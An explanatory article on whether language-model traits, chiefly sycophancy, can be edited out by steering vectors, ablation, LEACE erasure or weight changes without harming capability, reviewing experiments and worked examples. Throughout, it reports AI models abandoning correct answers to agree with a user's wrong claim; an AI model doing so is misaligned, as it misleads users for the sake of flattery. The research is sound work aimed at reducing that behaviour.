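# Can a language model's behavioural traits be edited without harming its general capability?

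## What does it mean for a trait to be a readout of general computation?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Besides knowledge and skills, these models have behavioural tendencies. For example, many agree with a user who is plainly wrong, and some invent facts. A tendency counts as a *trait* if the model shows it across many unrelated prompts. The standard example is sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or deferring to their opinions at the expense of accuracy.

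Developers would like to remove certain traits from a language model and leave everything else alone. One approach, a *trait edit*, is to find whatever in the network produces the trait and change only that. The edit may target the network's weights, the numbers that training fixes, or its activations, the numbers it computes afresh for each prompt. How well it works depends on how the network produces the trait. If a few parts produce flattery and do nothing else, an engineer can switch them off. But flattery may instead be a *readout*, a late step that turns information the model computes for many purposes into one particular behaviour.

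### One prompt inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a single prompt can introduce their parts. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a model a science question with four options, of which (D), helium, is correct. The model picks (D), but when the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, it picks (B). Both versions of the prompt end partway through the model's reply, just after an opening bracket, so the next token has to be a letter and the sycophancy is contained in that one prediction.

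The network begins by turning every token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. From then on each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write a layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

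Here x is the residual stream entering the layer. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the helium experiment, repeats the pair 32 times, and Qwen2.5-7B, another commonly tested model, repeats it 28 times.

Attention moves information between token positions. Each layer has a few dozen *attention heads* working in parallel (28 in Qwen2.5-7B). At the position where the model must answer, a head computes a query vector q and compares it with the key vector k_j of each position j so far. The weight it gives to position j is proportional to exp(q·k_j / √d), where d is the dimension of both vectors. The head then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions and adds the result to the residual stream. In the helium prompt, the user's opinion comes before the final bracket, so it can influence the answer only if at least one head moves information about it there.

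The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. It consists of *neurons*, 18,944 per layer in Qwen2.5-7B. Roughly, each neuron compares the residual stream with one fixed pattern and adds a fixed vector to it, depending on the match.

After the last layer the *output matrix* (also called the unembedding matrix) converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. Each token has its own column u in this matrix, and its logit is the dot product of that column with the final residual stream x. The model's preference for the user's answer over the correct one is therefore

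logit(B) − logit(D) = (u_B − u_D) · x

The vector x is the sum of the starting vector and everything that heads and neurons have added to it. Apart from the rescaling, the preference for hydrogen is therefore a sum of one term per component, some pushing towards (B) and some towards (D). Researchers can also use the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, to see how far an answer has formed by that layer.

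### Scoring traits and capability

The easiest way to score a trait is with two-choice items. Each item offers one answer that expresses the trait and one that does not, and the score is the share of items on which the model gives the trait-expressing answer the higher logit. This needs no judge, but it only covers behaviour that can be reduced to a choice between two labels. Alternatively, the model can write freely and a judge, often another language model, can grade how strongly each reply shows the trait. This is closer to what users see in practice, but the judge's errors affect the score.

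Scores for the same trait can measure rather different things. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, name a wrong option in every prompt and count how often the model picks it. A model that guessed blindly among four options would score 25% on that measure without any deference at all. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses a two-step test in which the model answers, the user challenges the answer, and the model answers again:

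sycophancy rate = (correct first answers that become wrong) / (all correct first answers)

Chen and colleagues go further and keep only questions that the model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly after the user has spoken, so before any edit the model is sycophantic on every question in their sample. A 20-point fall therefore doesn't represent the same improvement on each of these measures.

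*General capability* means performance on tasks unrelated to the trait, such as mathematics, factual questions and the writing of fluent text. Three benchmarks stand in for it again and again:

- MMLU tests academic knowledge with multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.
- GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning with grade-school word problems that take several steps.
- ARC tests school science with multiple-choice questions, in an easy and a harder set.

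The same question can test both capability and sycophancy. Wang et al. and Chen et al. build their sycophancy tests from MMLU. Accuracy on the question alone measures capability, and accuracy after the user has named a wrong answer measures resistance to sycophancy. An edit should increase this resistance without reducing accuracy on the question alone.

### Dedicated parts or a late readout

Suppose the network contained a handful of heads and neurons that did nothing except make the model favour whatever the user had said. They would contribute to the preference for hydrogen in the helium prompt, but they would be inactive while the model solved an equation or translated a recipe. Sycophancy would then have dedicated parts, and disabling them would not affect the model's ability to do those other tasks.

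The readout picture starts from the information that a sycophantic answer requires. The model has to represent what the user believes. It needs the same information to show a pupil where an argument went wrong, or to summarise a view that the user holds. It has to represent what is true, or there would be no correct answer to abandon, and Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, found that this information can be present in the activations even when the model's output is false. It probably also represents what would be polite, which matters for a letter of condolence as much as for flattery. On this picture sycophancy is what happens when a late step weighs these things against each other. A cartoon version would be

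pull towards agreeing = a · (user's belief) + b · (politeness) − c · (truth)

The quantities in brackets are also used in the model's other computations. Only the balance of a, b and c is specific to sycophancy, and whether a real network stores that balance separately from those other computations is an empirical question.

Every behaviour is trivially a readout, because the formula for logit(B) − logit(D) expresses any choice between two tokens as a dot product with the final residual stream. This holds for sycophancy and arithmetic alike. The claim is interesting only when it concerns how much of the computation feeding that dot product is specific to the trait. This is a matter of degree, so the two pictures are the ends of a scale. A head that carries the user's stated opinion to the answer position falls somewhere in the middle, since it can be essential to sycophancy and still be useful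 when the model has to correct the opinion. Chen and colleagues find early heads that carry the opinion, and later heads that fetch answers whether or not the user has stated an opinion.

To find where a model represents a piece of information, researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations at one layer. A probe on layer 20 might predict whether the user has just stated an opinion, but that would not show that anything later in the network uses the signal. The blog post *linear probes tell you where quantization will hurt* acknowledges this limitation of its own method. A component or direction is *load-bearing* if removing it changes the behaviour. Zou and colleagues similarly distinguish correlation, which accurate prediction can establish, from the results of experiments that stimulate or remove activity and measure what changes. The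 same interventions are used to edit traits.

### Steering, removal and changes to components

*Steering* adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. If h is the residual stream at some layer and v is a *direction*, a vector along which the trait varies, then

h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. If the vector points towards sycophancy, a positive α makes the model more sycophantic and a negative α makes it less so. In an example from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), a user is enthusiastic about eating only dessert. Llama 2 7B, steered at layer 13, calls this a great idea when α is 2 and advises against the diet when α is −2.

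*Removing a direction* deletes whatever part of the activation lies along v. If v has length 1,

h' = h − (v·h)v

The dot product v·h measures how much of the direction v is present in the activation h, and the removal formula subtracts exactly that amount. Steering with a negative α instead subtracts the same amount whatever the input, which Zou and colleagues count as a possible weakness. For example, if two token positions have components of 3 and −1 along v, steering with α = −2 changes them to 1 and −3, while removal changes both to 0. Removal also leaves an activation unchanged if it has no component along v. Both operations preserve everything at right angles to v at the layer where they act, but later layers compute from the altered vector, so the change can spread.

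An engineer can also *switch off or rewrite components*. Switching off a head usually means replacing its output with zeros, or with its average output over many prompts, to remove its particular contribution to the residual stream. Both this and removing a direction are called *ablation*. Scaling, a milder variant, multiplies the output by some factor. Patching replaces it with the same head's output on another prompt. In the helium case, the engineer could run the model on the bare question, store one head's output at the final position, and paste it into the run in which the user says hydrogen. If the answer returns to helium, the sycophantic answer depended on something in that head's original output.

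Rewriting changes the weights themselves, so the edit persists and needs no intervention at run time. Zhang and colleagues describe the basic form as ordinary training on a chosen subset of the weights w, with the rest frozen:

w_new = w − η∇L

where L is a loss that penalises the unwanted behaviour, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. A popular relative is *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes an entire weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, the product BA of two thin matrices, so that the model runs on W + BA. Weight edits shade into ordinary fine-tuning, and it is partly a matter of convention where targeted editing stops.

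All of this requires access to a model's internals, and most of the published experiments use open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters (individual weights). Chen and colleagues use three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and say that larger ones are untested.

### Where a direction comes from

Steering and removal both need a vector v, and the commonest recipe is a difference of means. It starts from N pairs of contrasting examples, say the same question with a sycophantic completion x⁺ and with an honest completion x⁻. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the residual stream h at one layer and one token position, and averages the differences:

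v = (1/N) Σ [h(x_i⁺) − h(x_i⁻)]

Dividing v by its length gives a unit direction. Averaging over many pairs cancels the subject matter, because a question about helium, for example, contributes helium to both sides of its pair. The average keeps whatever differs consistently between the sycophantic side and the honest one.

The direction captures whatever differs consistently between the paired prompts, which can include features nobody meant to capture. If the sycophantic answers were option (A) more often than (B), the direction would partly encode the letter A. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) deals with this confound by ending both prompts in a pair with the same answer token and recording the activation one token earlier. Other confounds are harder to remove, such as warmth, which tends to accompany agreeable replies.

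The pairs need not be multiple-choice. The pipeline in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) starts from a written description of a trait and generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours. The direction is the difference in activity between the responses that show the trait and those that do not. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* instead gets the direction from a trained probe. Zou and colleagues mostly use principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the paired differences vary most.

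Finding a direction that steers sycophancy doesn't show whether the model has a dedicated sycophancy mechanism or whether the trait is a readout of general computation. If dedicated heads wrote a sycophancy signal into the residual stream, a difference of means would pick it up. If there were no such signal, and sycophantic prompts only produced more weight on the user's belief, more politeness and less weight on the truth, the difference of means would be a blend of those three changes. Adding that blend would still make the model more sycophantic, but subtracting it could harm other tasks that rely on the same computations.

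Expectations about such edits differ accordingly. Zhang and colleagues describe steering as a way to improve safety while preserving general capabilities, but Anthropic found that steering against a trait after training could make the model less capable. An edit can target a trait that has its own parts, but if the trait is a readout, the edit may only be able to change the general computation behind it. It is then unclear whether anyone can remove the trait without harming something else the model needs.

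## Why would removing such a trait damage general capability?

The argument that a trait edit must harm other abilities has four steps. For sycophancy it goes:

1. Sycophancy is a readout of machinery that the model also uses for other tasks.
2. This readout has no part of its own that an engineer could edit separately.
3. To remove sycophancy, an engineer therefore has to change the shared machinery.
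4. Any such change harms the other tasks that use the machinery.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about how a particular network works, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 also assumes that the other tasks depend on exactly what the edit changes, that the edit is active while the model performs them, and that the rest of the network can't make up for the loss. Even then, the argument only gives a reason to expect some harm, which could be too small to matter.

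### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers at each position instead of a few thousand. The trait varies along the direction w = (1, 0), so the trait score w·h is simply the first number. Some capability, say choosing the right answer to a chemistry question, depends on the score along another direction, u = (0.6, 0.8). On one prompt the state is h = (2, 2.25), which gives

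trait score = w·h = 2

capability score = u·h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2.25 = 3

Removing w from the state changes it to (0, 2.25). The trait score is now 0, but the capability score has fallen to 0.8 × 2.25 = 1.8, although the edit was aimed only at the trait. In general,

loss = (w·h)(u·w)

which here is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The factor w·h measures how active the trait direction is on this prompt, and u·w measures how far the two directions overlap. There is no loss if either of them is zero. With u = (0, 1), for example, which is at right angles to w, the capability score is 2.25 both before and after the edit.

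Take u = (0.6, 0.8) again, and suppose that a late component reads the first number in the state and pushes the model towards agreement in proportion to it. Switching off this component removes the push but leaves the state at (2, 2.25) and the capability score at 3, because the trait was a readout of shared information. If a trait can work this way, step 2 of the argument is false.

Removing a component that contributes to both scores lowers both, even if the two directions are at right angles. Take u = (0, 1) again, and suppose that one neuron in an earlier layer contributed (1.5, 1.5) to the state. Switching it off leaves (0.5, 0.75), so the trait score falls from 2 to 0.5 and the capability score from 2.25 to 0.75. The engineer could instead rewrite the neuron's output as (0, 1.5), which lowers the trait score by the same amount and leaves the capability score at 2.25. The loss of capability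 therefore depends on the choice of edit as well as on the network.

### Superposition and overlapping directions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all at right angles to one another. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, language models represent many more features than that by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. The features interfere with each other slightly, but this does little harm because few of them are active at once. If this is right, any edit along one direction also shifts many others. Similarly, if there are more features than neurons, a single neuron has to take part in several unrelated features, and switching it off affects all of them. How much sharing there is in practice has to be measured.

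*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this worry. It uses the interference between features to derive an upper bound on the expected gap between a model's output after an intervention and the correct output. The bound only partly supports the argument, because it guarantees a small gap when interference is low but doesn't show that high interference must produce a large one. The paper also describes a way to reduce interference without changing performance on the target dataset, so overlap is not a fixed property of language models. Swapping two concepts inside the model worked much better after this reduction.

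The overlap between unrelated features could also be tiny. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. With that overlap instead of 0.6, the capability score in the example would fall from 3 to about 2.97.

Learned directions aren't random, however, and related features can overlap much more than random directions do. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compares features that affect how a model responds to harmful requests with features that encode the language of its reply. The cosine between the two (the dot product of their unit vectors) predicted how much an edit to the safety features disturbed the language and fluency of the output. In a Gemma model, where the cosine was only 0.16, amplifying the harm features raised harmful responses by about 4 percentage points and barely disturbed the language of the output.

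In the same paper, restricting the edit to safety features at right angles to the language features preserved the model's Vietnamese output but improved safety less. The two-dimensional example shows why safety improved less. The part of w at right angles to u points along (0.8, −0.6). Removing that direction from h keeps the capability score at 3 but lowers the trait score only from 2 to 1.8. If most of a trait's effect runs along a direction shared with capability, an edit that preserves that direction will leave most of the trait in place.

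Overlap can even cause an edit to improve a capability. *Value Entanglement* (2026) found overlapping directions in the residual stream for moral, grammatical and economic goodness, and tested how models rated sentences with one of the directions removed. Removing the moral direction improved the grammar ratings, apparently because moral information had been interfering with them. In the formula for the loss, this corresponds to a shared component that pushes the capability score the wrong way.

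### Ways around the shared machinery

Step 2, the claim that the readout has no dedicated component, is most plausible if the output matrix reads the trait directly from the final state. That matrix produces every token the model writes, so engineers can't switch it off for sycophancy alone. The claim is less plausible if a late head or neuron first compares the user's belief with the truth and then shifts the output towards agreement, because engineers could disable that component.

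The separately editable part also doesn't have to be a whole component. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) adapted models to specific tasks by adding trained vectors to the outputs of about 3% of the attention heads. This shows that a behavioural change can be made in a small part of the network, though other tasks may well use the same heads. *SCALPEL* (2026) trains low-rank weight changes, similar in form to LoRA, to remove one ability at a time from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Across 24 language tasks, performance on the target fell substantially while overall capability declined only slightly. But the model generally became worse at predicting text, especially after losing some abilities that involve a lot of writing. The paper attributes this to broad, shared circuitry. The model has only 1 billion parameters and the targets are abilities rather than traits, so the result makes selective weight edits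 plausible but doesn't show that they work on sycophancy.

An edit can also leave shared computation unchanged when the trait is absent. While the model solves an equation, the state in the example might be (0, 3.75), which again gives a capability score of 3. Removing w changes nothing, but steering with α = −2 still moves the state to (−2, 3.75) and lowers the capability score to 1.8. The two edits had the same effect on the original prompt, where h = (2, 2.25). An engineer could avoid this loss of capability by steering only when a detector finds the trait, or by adjusting the steering strength to the input.

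Finally, other components may compensate. If another head carries the same information, later layers may be able to recover what the capability depends on, but they may also recover what the trait depends on. Compensation therefore makes damage less likely, but it also makes the trait harder to remove.

### Some damage and large damage

If a model's features overlap even slightly, an edit strong enough to change behaviour will probably disturb something else. The model's answers won't necessarily get worse. In the example, suppose the edit lowers the correct option's score from 3 to 1.8 and leaves the best wrong option at 1.5. The model still chooses the correct option. If the wrong option had scored 2, the model would now get the question wrong. The score on a benchmark that only counts correct answers can therefore stay flat as an edit gets stronger, and then fall.

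Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, work out how quickly the benefits and the harms of steering grow. They score behaviour from −1 to +1 and define helpfulness as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If B₀ is the behaviour score without steering and r is the steering strength, they prove that

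behaviour ≥ tanh(c·r + artanh(B₀))

where c depends on the model and on how well the steering vector separates good answers from bad ones. Unless B₀ is very close to −1, this lower bound rises roughly in proportion to r at first. For helpfulness they prove an upper bound, which can be written as

helpfulness ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀)·a·(1 + k·r²))

where P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, and a and k are positive numbers that depend on the model and the question. The bound holds with high probability rather than with certainty. Near r = 0 it falls in proportion to r², and for very strong steering it approaches zero.

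The harm grows with the square of the steering strength, r, assuming that steering acts like random noise on questions unrelated to the steered behaviour. This noise would raise the scores of some likely answers and lower others. To a first approximation these changes cancel, leaving only an effect proportional to r². Halving the strength would then halve the benefit but cut the harm to a quarter. If full strength lowered accuracy by 8 points, half strength would lower it by about 2.

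Wolf and colleagues report that the noise assumption fits their measurements, but it conflicts with the readout argument. If sycophancy and question answering share a computation, changes along the trait direction aren't random with respect to the correct answer. In the two-dimensional example, steering by α changes the capability score by 0.6α, so the loss grows in proportion to the steering strength, even when steering is weak. Weak steering does little harm to tasks unrelated to the trait, but this isn't guaranteed for tasks that use the same information as the trait.

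### The smallest edit that removes a concept

Some of the damage comes from edits that change more than they need to. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) found the smallest edit to a model's activations that achieves *linear guardedness* for a concept, such as whether a reply is sycophantic. Linear guardedness means that no linear classifier can predict the concept's label from the edited activations better than one that ignores the activations. They prove that this holds exactly when the average edited activation is the same for every value of the label, or equivalently when every coordinate of the edited activations has zero covariance with the label.

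Many edits satisfy this condition. Among those of the form Px + b, for a fixed matrix P and vector b, the one with the smallest mean squared change to the activations is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Q then projects onto the directions that covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

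In the two-dimensional example, suppose the trait shifts only the average of the first coordinate, both coordinates have mean 0 and the same variance, and their correlation is 0.5. Ordinary removal sets the first coordinate to 0. LEACE sets it to half the second coordinate, which is the part of the first that the second predicts. That part has no covariance with the trait, so LEACE can keep it. The state (2, 2.25) becomes (1.125, 2.25), and the capability score is 2.475, compared with 1.8 after ordinary removal.

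Even the smallest edit that erases a concept can do severe damage if the model depends heavily on that concept. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) at every layer of several language models. They measured the error in predicting text in bits per byte, where lower is better. LLaMA 7B's error rose from 0.69 to 1.73. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions, and the error stayed at 0.69. Pythia 6.9B's error rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

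The damage depends on the erasure method too. SAL, an earlier method that also guarantees linear guardedness but makes a larger change, raised LLaMA 7B's error to 3.24. An experimenter who had tried only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

Erasing gender did much less damage than erasing part of speech. The same researchers removed gender from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, and used the edited activations to predict people's professions from short biographies. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the classifier's gender bias dropped from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited activations, it partly compensated for the edit, but it recovered some of the unwanted behaviour along with the capability. Accuracy rose to 78.1% and bias to 0.158. The gender experiment changed one layer and the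 part-of-speech experiment changed all of them, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly comparable. Neither concept is a behavioural trait like sycophancy, and Belrose and colleagues themselves call for tests on narrower concepts with behavioural measures.

### What erasure does not guarantee about behaviour

LEACE removes linear information about a label, but a trait is a way of using information. Erasing information about the user's belief could disable helpful corrections as well as deference, because both may depend on it. The smallest change in activations is also not necessarily the smallest change in behaviour, because a small shift along a direction that many tasks use can do more harm than a large shift along one that no task uses.

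The model's later layers may also still be able to recover the concept, because they are nonlinear and linear guardedness only rules out linear predictors. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, notes in a follow-up post that the method is optimal only among edits of the form Px + b. In another post, the group warns that a variant that uses the concept labels directly can increase the information that nonlinear methods can extract.

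Simpler removal methods may not hide the concept from linear classifiers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) estimated sets of directions associated with a text's language, using averages or differences between translations. After these directions were removed, a linear classifier could still identify the language. The most prominent directions also weren't reliably the ones that influenced behaviour most. The edit that seemed to improve reasoning most also made the model stop answering in the language the user had asked for, which a score for correct reasoning alone would not have shown.

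The confounds that can contaminate a difference of means also affect LEACE. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study this with image models and a collection of 19,237 chest X-rays. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase is the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. They show that the direction LEACE removes is then a mixture:

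erased direction = tube differences within each diagnosis + k·(average with collapsed lung − average without)

The number k grows with the association between tubes and collapsed lungs. The second term points along the task's direction, so erasing the tube also removes evidence about the lung. A modified version of LEACE that removes only the differences within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost accuracy for linear classifiers, but it no longer hides the tube across the whole collection. A proof by He and colleagues shows that when the task and the concept are associated, no edit can preserve a linear signal for the task while hiding the concept from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis.

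If every sycophantic example in a dataset gives a wrong answer and every honest example gives a right one, the direction extracted from them could reflect correctness as well as sycophancy. Removing that direction could then lower accuracy even if the model's sycophancy mechanism were entirely separate from its general capabilities. So a fall in capability after an edit isn't enough to show that the trait came from mechanisms the model also uses for other tasks.

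### Lessons from editing single facts

Before researchers turned to traits, many of them tried to edit individual facts. A fact in this literature is a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit might replace "Tim Cook, is the CEO of, Google" with "Tim Cook, is the CEO of, Apple", and should leave the model's answers on everything else unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, made such edits one after another and tested the models on general benchmarks. For Llama2-7B, the accuracy on MMLU in per cent was:

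| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | not reported | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |

ROME, MEMIT and PMET locate the weights that seem to hold a fact and rewrite them, while MEND trains a separate network to produce the weight changes. Guessing on MMLU would score about 25%, so a score near zero means the model no longer gives usable answers. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models returned empty strings or random characters. Other abilities declined along with MMLU scores. For example, the score on GSM8K fell from 14.4% to 4.2% after 50 edits with ROME.

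These results are from an earlier generation of models and methods, but they show that small, targeted changes to shared weights can add up to a collapse in general ability. The outcome also depends heavily on the combination of method and model. PMET preserved Llama2-7B's scores through 1,000 edits, yet Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, scored zero after 20. Li and colleagues focused on general abilities and not on whether the models retained the edited facts, so stable scores could in principle come from edits that had little effect.

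Removing a trait could damage general capability more than editing a fact does, or less. A fact concerns one subject and one relation, so editing it should affect very few prompts. Sycophancy can appear when a user makes a false claim about helium or shares a weak poem, so the edit has to work across unrelated subjects, and there are far more places where it could disturb something the model needs. But a trait edit is usually a single intervention, whereas the models edited with ROME and MEMIT collapsed after dozens or hundreds of successive changes to their weights. Steering doesn't change the weights at all. A trait edit also only has to weaken an existing tendency, not store anything new.

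## What is the evidence that traits are readouts of machinery the model already had?

Step 1 of the argument is that a trait such as sycophancy is a readout of machinery that the model also uses for other tasks. One test is to compare the layers where a probe detects a trait with the layers where damage weakens it. If the trait is a late readout, the probe should detect it most clearly in layers after those that produce it. Another test is to examine what *fine-tuning*, the further training of a model that already works, changes inside the network. Developers create much of a chat model's character by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mostly redirects existing machinery, the resulting traits should have few parts of their own.

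### Readable layers and load-bearing layers

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, and some layers tolerate this better than others. The blog post *linear probes tell you where quantization will hurt* describes training a probe at every layer, protecting the layers where the probes worked best and compressing the rest heavily. On sharply defined tasks such as recognising names in text, this kept accuracy at 99–100% with an average of 5 bits per weight, while compressing every layer equally cut it to between 16% and 41%.

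The method assumes that a model uses information in the same layers where a probe can read it. In a later experiment, the same researcher tested this assumption on sycophancy, agreeableness and risk-seeking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 28 layers. A pair of system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation) switched each trait on or off, and a probe at each layer learned to tell the two conditions apart. The probe for sycophancy did best at layer 21, separating the two conditions by 20.2 standard deviations on new items. The probes for agreeableness and risk-seeking did best at layer 20, with separations of 16.3 and 15.1 standard deviations. A probe for parts of speech did best at layer 2.

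To find the load-bearing layers, the researcher compressed one layer at a time to 2 bits per weight and counted how often the damaged model still preferred the trait-expressing answer on about 150 two-choice items. Compression this coarse harms everything the model does, so the experiment needed a matched control. The control was a set of ARC science questions, padded with a short biography to make the prompts equally long. Sycophancy lost clearly more than the control in two places:

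| Compressed part | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after | Loss in sycophancy | Loss in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of layer 19 | 97% | 55% | 42 points | 17 points |
| Feed-forward block of layer 18 | 97% | 44% | 53 points | 25 points |

The researcher also ranked all 56 attention and feed-forward blocks by how much more they mattered to sycophancy than to the control. The feed-forward block of layer 18 ranked first, with an excess of 28 points. The attention block of layer 14 had an excess of 25, and those of layers 13, 12 and 16 had 12, 9 and 8. The researcher estimates that the layers that matter most to sycophancy come roughly six layers before those where a probe reads it best. That fits the attention blocks in the middle of the network, but layers 18 and 19 are only two or three layers before the probe's peak.

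Such a gap is unsurprising because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Suppose layers 12, 13 and 14 each add 1 along the sycophancy direction through their attention heads, and later layers add nothing in that direction. A probe at layer 21 still reads 3. Damaging layer 14 reduces the signal to 2, but damaging layer 21 leaves it intact. The probe may even work better at layer 21 than at layer 14 if the layers in between have removed some unrelated variation.

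Random guessing gives about 50% on two-choice items, so the scores of 55% and 44% could come from a model that has stopped deferring to users or from one that is confused. The control shows that confusion caused some of the loss. The probes also learned to distinguish system prompts, so they may have partly detected the instruction to be sycophantic rather than the tendency itself.

Agreeableness and risk-seeking never lost more than the control at any layer. The agreeableness result is informative because the score began at 99%, leaving plenty of room for a specific loss. Risk-seeking began at 43%, already below the score for guessing, so confusion could hardly have lowered it. If traits are readouts of general machinery, damage to that machinery should harm the trait and the control together, which fits the agreeableness result. But a trait that depended on many small dedicated parts, spread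 over many layers, could give the same result. Even sycophancy hardly depended on single parts, as individual heads in layer 19, or eighths of the feed-forward block in layer 18, changed it by 3 points at most.

### Information that a model contains but does not use

The distinction between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses predates research on traits. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Amnesic Probing* using BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's last layer, then removed the direction the classifier used. They repeated this on what was left until no classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

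Before anything was removed, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly in a version of the test where it could see the word it had to predict. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
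| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Coarse part-of-speech information was only slightly easier to detect, but removing it lowered performance by 32 points. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal hurt performance, although six cases are too few to establish much.

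The control matters most in the first row. Removing 738 directions leaves so little of BERT's activation space that even random removal ruined word prediction, so only about 5 points of the loss are specific to grammatical relations. For phrases, Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the boundaries in earlier layers but no longer use them by the last. Removing phrase boundaries did lower accuracy slightly, by about 1 point, when they hid the word that BERT had to predict. So finding no effect at one layer doesn't prove that the model never uses the information.

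### Personality directions that read better than they steer

Studies of the Big Five, the personality dimensions psychologists use most, found a similar gap in chat models. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than most in this field, answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. This gave every character a score on each dimension and a description in its own words. The researchers then put these descriptions in the prompt, recorded the model's activations while it answered ordinary questions, and fitted a linear regression to predict the personality scores from the activations. The regression weights gave one direction per dimension at each layer.

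The directions generalised well as probes. At the end of a prompt about an adjective, they separated activations for adjectives that suggested a high score from those for adjectives that suggested a low one, most clearly in the middle to late layers. To test steering, Frising and Balcells had the model choose the five statements that described it from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. Directions computed from the average activation over the whole prompt shifted these choices steadily from one extreme to the other. Directions computed from the prompt's last token, which had separated the adjectives well, didn't steer reliably.

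Even the steering that worked had no observable effect on the choices when the prompt described an extraverted character. The researchers saw little change in open-ended answers, though they had no good measure of personality in free text and note that the effect might be real but subtle. They couldn't steer more strongly because the model produced gibberish above a certain strength.

A direction can be good for reading and bad for steering for a purely statistical reason. Suppose that the activations of extraverted and introverted characters differ by 2 on average in one coordinate, where the variance within each group is 4, and by 0.5 in another, where the variance is only 0.05. If the coordinates are otherwise uncorrelated, the best linear classifier weights each of them by its difference divided by its variance:

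first coordinate: 2 / 4 = 0.5

second coordinate: 0.5 / 0.05 = 10

The classifier relies almost entirely on the second coordinate because it is less noisy, but the groups differ mostly in the first. Steering along the classifier's direction would therefore barely change the first coordinate, while steering along the difference of means, (2, 0.5), would change mostly that coordinate.

*The Steerable Self* compared such methods on small Llama chat models. Adding a difference-of-means vector raised a judge's ratings of the targeted personality trait by about 25% at the best layer. Steering along a probe's direction and removing a direction did not change behaviour reliably, even though all three methods had the same peak layers. Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!*, apparently a later version of the same study, reports partial control with the two weaker methods and large differences between traits: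 agreeableness and extraversion responded best, while neuroticism was hard to change in either direction. The study tested whether each method could both strengthen and weaken a trait, which put removal at a disadvantage because it can only take away what is already there.

The best layers for steering a trait also tend to come earlier than the best layers for reading it. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along eight personality scales and found the largest effects between layers 5 and 18 of 32. They measured these effects with questionnaires, and Frising and Balcells found that steering can change questionnaire answers while hardly changing free text.

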